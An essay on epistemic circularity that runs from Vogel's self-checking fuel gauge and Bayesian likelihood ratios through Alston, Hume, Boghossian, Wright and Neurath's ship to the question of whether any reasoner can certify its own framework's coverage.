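In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, whose car has an accurate fuel gauge. She has no evidence about whether the gauge is accurate. One morning it reads "full", so she concludes that the tank is full. She also remembers what the gauge read, so she concludes that it was right on this occasion. After a month of this she has a record of thirty correct readings and infers that the gauge is reliable. Vogel called this *bootstrapping*, and nearly everyone thinks something is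 wrong with it.

Bayes' rule shows the fault. Roxanne's evidence is that the reading matches her belief about the tank. But she got that belief from the reading, so the probability of a match is 1 whether or not the gauge is reliable. The *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable, is therefore 1, and the odds don't change no matter how many mornings she repeats the check.

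A dipstick, by contrast, can provide evidence that the gauge works, but only because it could also disagree with the gauge. Suppose the two each have five possible readings, a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95 per cent of the time, and a broken one agrees only by chance, one time in five. Each agreement multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. Three agreements multiply them by about 107, which turns even odds into a probability of 99 per cent. A disagreement multiplies them by 0.05/0.8, or 1/16.

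Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, excludes other evidence by having Roxanne's brother drive the car or add fuel each day. Otherwise she might learn something from the pattern of readings, for example if the needle fell from full to empty while the car was parked. Titelbaum compares Roxanne with a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester has plenty and tells the truth all evening, but the king learns nothing, because he would have heard much the same either way.

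Titelbaum calls this kind of self-check a *no-lose investigation*. The investigator starts with no justified belief about some claim and knows that the investigation can't produce evidence against it. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification won't let such an investigation justify the claim whenever the claim is true. Guido Melchior draws a narrower conclusion, that a procedure which would approve a source whether or not it was reliable doesn't *check* the source.

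In 1939 the astronomer Arthur Eddington told a story that raises the same problem for coverage. A scientist studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh, and after many catches concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. The catches would have been the same even if the sea had been full of smaller creatures. Tiny bones in a large fish's stomach would be better evidence of what the sea contains, because a creature the net misses would have left a trace in one it catches.

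### Regress, circle or assumption

A driver who doubts the dipstick can shine a torch into the tank, but that check relies on eyesight. The ancient Greek sceptics argued that anyone who tries to justify everything has only three options. They can keep giving new reasons forever, reuse an earlier one, or stop at something they merely assume.

William Alston worked out the circular option for perception. The obvious way to show that perception is reliable is to collect many perceptual beliefs and count how many were true. But people check those beliefs by looking again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the premises of such an argument don't include its conclusion, since they are about particular beliefs, such as that a cup was on the table at noon. But anyone who kept defending those premises would eventually appeal to the reliability of perception.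 Alston called arguments of this kind *epistemically circular*. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid had compared them to asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

This comparison slightly understates how well perception can reveal its own errors. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if vision made random mistakes, it would produce many conflicting beliefs, and people would notice. Looking twice is therefore a test for random error, but it doesn't detect an error that is the same each time, because the second look agrees with the first.

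Roderick Chisholm revived an ancient version of the difficulty, the *problem of the criterion*, and illustrated it with apples. To sort good apples from bad, a person needs to know the marks of a good apple. To check that those marks are the right ones, the person needs some apples already known to be good. Similarly, people need reliable methods to tell which beliefs are true, but to check whether a method is reliable, they need beliefs they already know to be true. Chisholm started from particular things he took himself to know, such as that he had hands, and judged methods by whether their results agreed with them. He admitted that this begs the question against anyone who starts from a method, and against skeptics, who accept neither starting point.

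David Hume found that reasoning from experience is circular. Bread has nourished people so far, so they expect it to nourish them tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his argument as a dilemma. A demonstrative argument, whose premises guarantee its conclusion, can't support this expectation, because it isn't contradictory to suppose that nature will change. A probable argument relies on experience, so it assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the point in question.

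Hume thought that habit, not reason, leads people to expect the future to resemble the past. He didn't tell them to stop reasoning this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes that his *Treatise* (1739) even gives eight rules for judging causes and effects.

Attempts to justify deduction also lead to a regress. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a tortoise accepts two premises: that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles says the two sides must then be equal to each other, but the tortoise asks why. He persuades it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion, but the tortoise still asks why it should accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a fourth premise, then a fifth, and when the narrator returns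 months later, Achilles has a thousand and one in his notebook. The tortoise is unwilling to draw a conclusion from the premises it accepts, and another premise cannot change that.

Saul Kripke raised a related difficulty. Boghossian and Wright (2024) discuss it in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* as a challenge to Quine's view that experience could lead people to revise logic. Imagine someone who has never applied a universal statement to a particular case. A teacher tells them that every universal statement applies to each particular case. This advice is itself a universal statement, so to use it on "all ravens are black", they would have to do what they have never done. So it is hard to see how anyone could adopt such a rule because of evidence in its favour.

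### Rules that support themselves

Richard Braithwaite pointed out in 1953 that an argument can be circular without assuming what it sets out to prove. A *premise-circular* argument has its conclusion among its premises, so it could "prove" anything. A *rule-circular* argument uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is reliable.

Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, gives an example using *modus ponens*, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q". By the truth table for "if", whenever "P" and "if P, then Q" are true, "Q" is true. Suppose both are true. Then "Q" is true, so the rule never leads from truths to a falsehood. The step to "'Q' is true" is itself an instance of modus ponens.

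In 1958 Max Black defended induction in a similar way, arguing that it has mostly worked and so will probably work next time. But a *counter-inductivist*, who expects the next case to differ from most earlier ones, can likewise argue that counter-induction has mostly failed and so will probably work next time.

| | Induction | Counter-induction |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Most uses of induction have succeeded. | Most uses of counter-induction have failed. |
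| Rule | Expect the next case to be like most earlier ones. | Expect the next case to be unlike most earlier ones. |
| Conclusion | The next use of induction will succeed. | The next use of counter-induction will succeed. |

Both premises may well be true, and each conclusion follows by its own rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a rule-circular argument is acceptable only if there is no specific reason to doubt the rule. But a long run of failures is a reason to doubt counter-induction only for someone who expects the failures to continue, and the counter-inductivist expects the opposite.

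Counter-induction is sometimes correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) describes an urn that starts with ten red and ten white balls. Someone draws nine without putting any back, and six of them are white. Seven of the remaining eleven balls are red, so the next one will probably be red, although most so far have been white. Whether the next draw is likely to match most of the earlier ones depends on what is in the urn.

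### Rules that give words their meaning

Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, accept that nobody can be required to have a non-circular justification for every rule they use. But they aren't satisfied with the answer that justification must stop somewhere and that basic rules are a good place to stop, since this would excuse bad rules as easily as good ones.

In 1960 Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", with two rules of inference. One rule allows a step from "A" to "A tonk B", and the other allows a step from "A tonk B" to "B". Together they allow any statement to be derived from any other. Someone who reasoned this way could also use these rules to argue that the rules themselves are reliable.

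Boghossian excludes tonk by accepting rule-circular arguments only for rules that give a word its meaning. A person who never inferred "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q" wouldn't mean *if* by "if". Without rules of this kind, people couldn't believe that modus ponens is valid, so Boghossian thinks they may use the rules before they have justified them. The rules for "tonk" don't give it any meaning. If "A" is true and "B" is false, the first rule is safe only if "A tonk B" is true, and the second only if it is false.

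Boghossian also argues that Quine's account of logic fails the demand for non-circular justification. On that account, people choose the combination of theory and logic that best fits their observations. Choosing takes logic, because they have to reason that the best combination is the one with a certain feature, that a particular combination has that feature, and that it is therefore the best. So a ban on circular arguments would rule out an empirical justification of basic logic along with every other kind.

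Timothy Williamson gave what is probably the most damaging objection to the link between rules and meanings, using a case from the logician Vann McGee. Before the 1980 US presidential election, polls showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with John Anderson, another Republican, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and it was true that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan, it would be Anderson. Modus ponens leads to "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", which was not reasonable to believe, because Carter was second. McGee concluded that modus ponens sometimes fails. Most logicians disagree with him, but nobody thinks he misunderstands the word "if".

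Boghossian could restrict his claim to simple conditionals, for which McGee accepts modus ponens, but people would then need another justification for using the rule in the remaining cases. Boghossian also acknowledges that he can't fully explain what makes a rule part of a word's meaning, and that his argument couldn't persuade anyone who doubted modus ponens. He concludes that a justification can be genuine without being able to convince a sceptic.

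Peter Strawson had tried something similar for induction in 1952. He argued that part of what people mean by "rational" is believing a generalisation more firmly when there are more favourable cases from more varied circumstances. If so, asking whether it is rational to use induction is like asking whether bachelors are unmarried. But Strawson granted that no definition can settle whether induction will keep working, which is what someone who asks about tomorrow's bread wants to know.

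### Knowledge without a prior check

Vogel meant the Roxanne case as an argument against *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, gauge and inferences are all reliable, so a simple reliabilist has to say she is justified in trusting the gauge. Reliabilism is a form of *externalism*, the view that a belief can be justified by facts the believer knows nothing about.

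There is a good case for externalism. A two-year-old who sees a dog knows it is there without ever having wondered whether vision is reliable. If children first had to establish that vision is reliable, they could never learn anything by looking. Alston therefore held that an epistemically circular argument can justify its conclusion. If perception is in fact reliable, the beliefs in its track record are justified, and people can infer from them that perception is reliable.

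Alston himself saw the difficulty with this. A fortune-teller can just as well say that *if* crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its record will show it. People who ask whether a method is reliable usually want to tell good methods from bad ones, and learning that a good method would pass its own test doesn't help them do that.

Ernest Sosa responded by distinguishing *animal* knowledge, which needs only a true belief from a reliable source, from *reflective* knowledge, which also needs a coherent view of why the source is reliable. The child has the first kind and an adult may have both. Stewart Cohen and James Van Cleve object that Roxanne could get from animal to reflective knowledge by the same easy steps, because her conclusion about the gauge fits perfectly with her other beliefs.

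Michael Bergmann thinks that epistemic circularity does harm only when someone has doubts. A person who seriously doubts their colour vision can't recover trust in it by looking at coloured things, because the doubt has already undermined whatever they would learn. Someone without doubts hasn't lost that trust and can safely reason in a circle. This seems right about the doubter, but Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge. She has no idea whether it works, and she still has no idea after a month of readings.

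Cohen considered requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they can learn anything from it. This requirement blocks Roxanne's reasoning, but it also prevents everyone else from learning anything from any source, since nobody could learn that a first source was reliable without using another. Van Cleve accepts easy knowledge to avoid this result, but Titelbaum isn't willing to. He suggests, without claiming to have proved it, that a theory can exclude no-lose investigations and still allow justified beliefs only by giving up either externalism or *closure*, the principle that whatever follows from justified beliefs is itself justified. Giving up closure is also hard to accept, because it means saying that Roxanne can be justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, but not that the two match.

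### Trust without evidence

In the notes published as *On Certainty* (1969), Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that some assumptions are exempt from checking. A chemist who gets a strange result may suspect the sample or the scales, but not that the laboratory came into existence five minutes ago. Wittgenstein compared such assumptions to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." On his view, people don't know their hinges or have evidence for them, but they need them to gather evidence for anything else. He may also have thought that hinges are neither true nor false, which is hard to believe of "perception is reliable".

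Crispin Wright (2004) treats hinges as ordinary claims that could be false. He argues that people have an *entitlement* to rely on them, a warrant that doesn't depend on evidence. Every inquiry takes something for granted, so someone who refused to rely on anything unproved would be paralysed rather than more rigorous. On this view, Roxanne's reasoning fails because nobody needs to trust a particular fuel gauge in order to inquire, so she has no entitlement to trust hers without evidence. People have a warrant to trust perception from the start, so they don't acquire it by looking around.

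Duncan Pritchard objects that Wright has shown only that it is practical to trust one's faculties. If an old rope bridge is a hiker's only way home, crossing it may be sensible, but the hiker's need to get home is no evidence that the ropes will hold. A sceptic can agree that people should go on using their eyes and still deny that they have any reason to think what they see is real. Alston once defended established ways of forming beliefs on openly practical grounds, but later gave up the argument.

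### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Otto Neurath wrote in 1932 that people are like sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. *Coherentists* hold that beliefs don't need a foundation, because they are justified by how well they support one another. For example, a fuel gauge, a dipstick, a fuel receipt and the miles driven since the last fill-up can each reveal a fault in the others, and none has to be shown reliable first.

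The usual objection to treating coherence as evidence of reliability is that a good novel is coherent too. A more exact objection comes from work by Erik Olsson and others on witnesses. Suppose that one of ten people committed a crime, and that two witnesses independently name the same man. If both are guessing, each is as likely to name him if he is innocent as if he is guilty, so the probability of his guilt stays at 10 per cent. Now suppose that each witness has a one in five chance of having seen the culprit, and otherwise guesses. Each would name the man with probability 0.28 if he is guilty and 0.08 if he isn't, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. Multiplying the two witnesses' ratios gives 12.25, which raises the probability of his guilt from 10 to about 58 per cent. Agreement between independent witnesses can therefore make a claim much more probable, but only if each witness has some credibility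 alone.

Yudkowsky's essay recommends something close to Neurath's repairs. He treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question about an ordinary object. Natural selection would have removed brains that were hopeless at reasoning, but it shaped the surviving ones for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, so he expects them to work better on some problems than on others. He uses his own brain to reach this conclusion because he has nothing else to use, and his brain would also make any decision to trust a computer program instead.

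People have found real faults this way. In 1796 the British Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, dismissed an assistant who recorded the times of stars crossing a wire in the telescope almost a second later than he did. Friedrich Bessel later compared experienced astronomers and found that they differed too, some by more than a second. Observatories began to measure each observer's delay and correct for it. Astronomers had used their own timing to discover that it was unreliable. Comparing observers couldn't reveal a delay they all shared, so astronomers built machines that moved an artificial star past the wire at a known time.

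Yudkowsky distinguishes this kind of loop from plain circular logic. His example is a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one saying that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sentences support each other, but nothing connects the paper to any helium, so the figure could be right only by an extraordinary coincidence. A brain, by contrast, is connected to the world because it evolved there and receives light from it.

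The evidence for that connection comes from the same brain, and a counter-inductivist who carried out the same examination would approve of counter-induction. Yudkowsky accepts that people with a circular argument can always call it a reflective loop, and he leaves it to common sense to tell the two apart. He replies that the alternatives are worse, because someone who declines to examine their methods with those methods can't examine them at all. This is good advice for a reasoner whose methods are already fairly sound, but following it doesn't show that they are.

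### No certificate, but still justified

Even if nobody can show without circularity that their basic methods are reliable, it doesn't follow that nobody is justified in believing anything, though people often make this inference. The inference also requires the premise that a method can justify a belief only if its user already has a non-circular argument for the method's reliability.

The answers above all accept that no such argument exists for the methods they discuss. They reject the extra premise because each identifies something else that can justify a belief.

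| Answer | What justifies beliefs without a certificate |
|---|---|
| Alston, Sosa and Bergmann | the fact that the method is reliable |
| Wright | an entitlement that needs no evidence |
| Coherentists | support from other beliefs |
| Boghossian, for logic | the rule's part in the meaning of a word |
| Yudkowsky | the best examination that present methods allow |

Wittgenstein partly belongs with them. He denied that people can justify their hinges, but not that they can justify what they find out while taking those hinges for granted. Reid is harder to place because he thought the reliability of human faculties was self-evident and needed no argument. To explain how people know this, he appealed to a further faculty, common sense. But the reliability of common sense then rests on common sense itself, which is like judging a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest.

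Rejecting the extra premise helps defend ordinary beliefs more than it helps defend the belief that a framework leaves nothing out. An externalist can say that someone who sees a cup is justified in believing it is there because vision reliably detects cups. To defend the belief about the framework in the same way, the externalist would have to name a process that reliably detects gaps. Eddington's scientist had no such process, and scientists' record of overlooking alternatives suggests that people in general are not very good at detecting gaps.

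### Does the claim refute itself?

The claim that no embedded reasoner can certify its own framework's coverage without circular reasoning applies to every possible embedded reasoner, including those with methods no human has imagined. Critics can object that anyone who asserts it must have surveyed all possible frameworks, and so would need a framework that covers them all and would have to be sure that it did.

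A claim about all frameworks doesn't require a description of each one, though part of this objection assumes it does. In the same way, the proof that no fraction equals √2 applies to fractions that nobody has ever written down.

Boghossian raises a more serious objection to scepticism about logic. If nobody is justified in using deduction, nobody is justified in accepting a conclusion reached by deduction, including the sceptic's. The ancient sceptics had an answer. They compared their arguments to a ladder that a person kicks away after climbing it. They used their opponents' standards against them, so they didn't have to believe the conclusion themselves. This kept them from contradicting themselves but left them with nothing to assert.

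Boghossian's argument doesn't apply to the claim about certificates. If that claim is true, the person who makes it has no certificate for the framework they used to reach it. This would undermine the claim only if people needed a certificate to be justified, which is the extra premise again. So the charge of self-refutation holds only against someone who accepts that premise.

The claim can also take the form of a conditional. If a reasoner's framework includes every concept, assumption and method it reasons with, then any argument it gives relies on that framework, so it can't give a certificate independent of that framework. Showing this requires no survey. It does rely on logic, so the conclusion is necessary only relative to logic, but its proponents need nothing stronger.

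The conditional is safe because it is nearly true by definition, which is also its weakness. Under it, any argument that uses part of the framework is circular, even if nobody doubts that part. A more interesting question is whether a reasoner could certify the whole framework using only a small, trusted part, such as elementary logic. Logic alone isn't enough, because the world could, without contradiction, contain something the framework doesn't describe. The reasoner would have to add something, and whether a modest addition would be enough isn't a matter of definition. The conditional also allows a reasoner who acquires new methods to certify its old framework, much as a stronger system of arithmetic can prove the consistency of a weaker one.

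A defender can instead hold the claim as a fallible generalisation. Every certificate that philosophers have examined turned out to rely on what it was supposed to certify, so the next one probably will too. This induction uses the defender's own framework and claims only reasonable support, so it doesn't contradict itself. But the sample includes only human attempts, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of reasoner. And if people regularly overlook serious alternatives, they may have overlooked a way to construct a certificate. A defender who uses the history of science to cast doubt on claims of coverage has to accept the same doubt about this generalisation.
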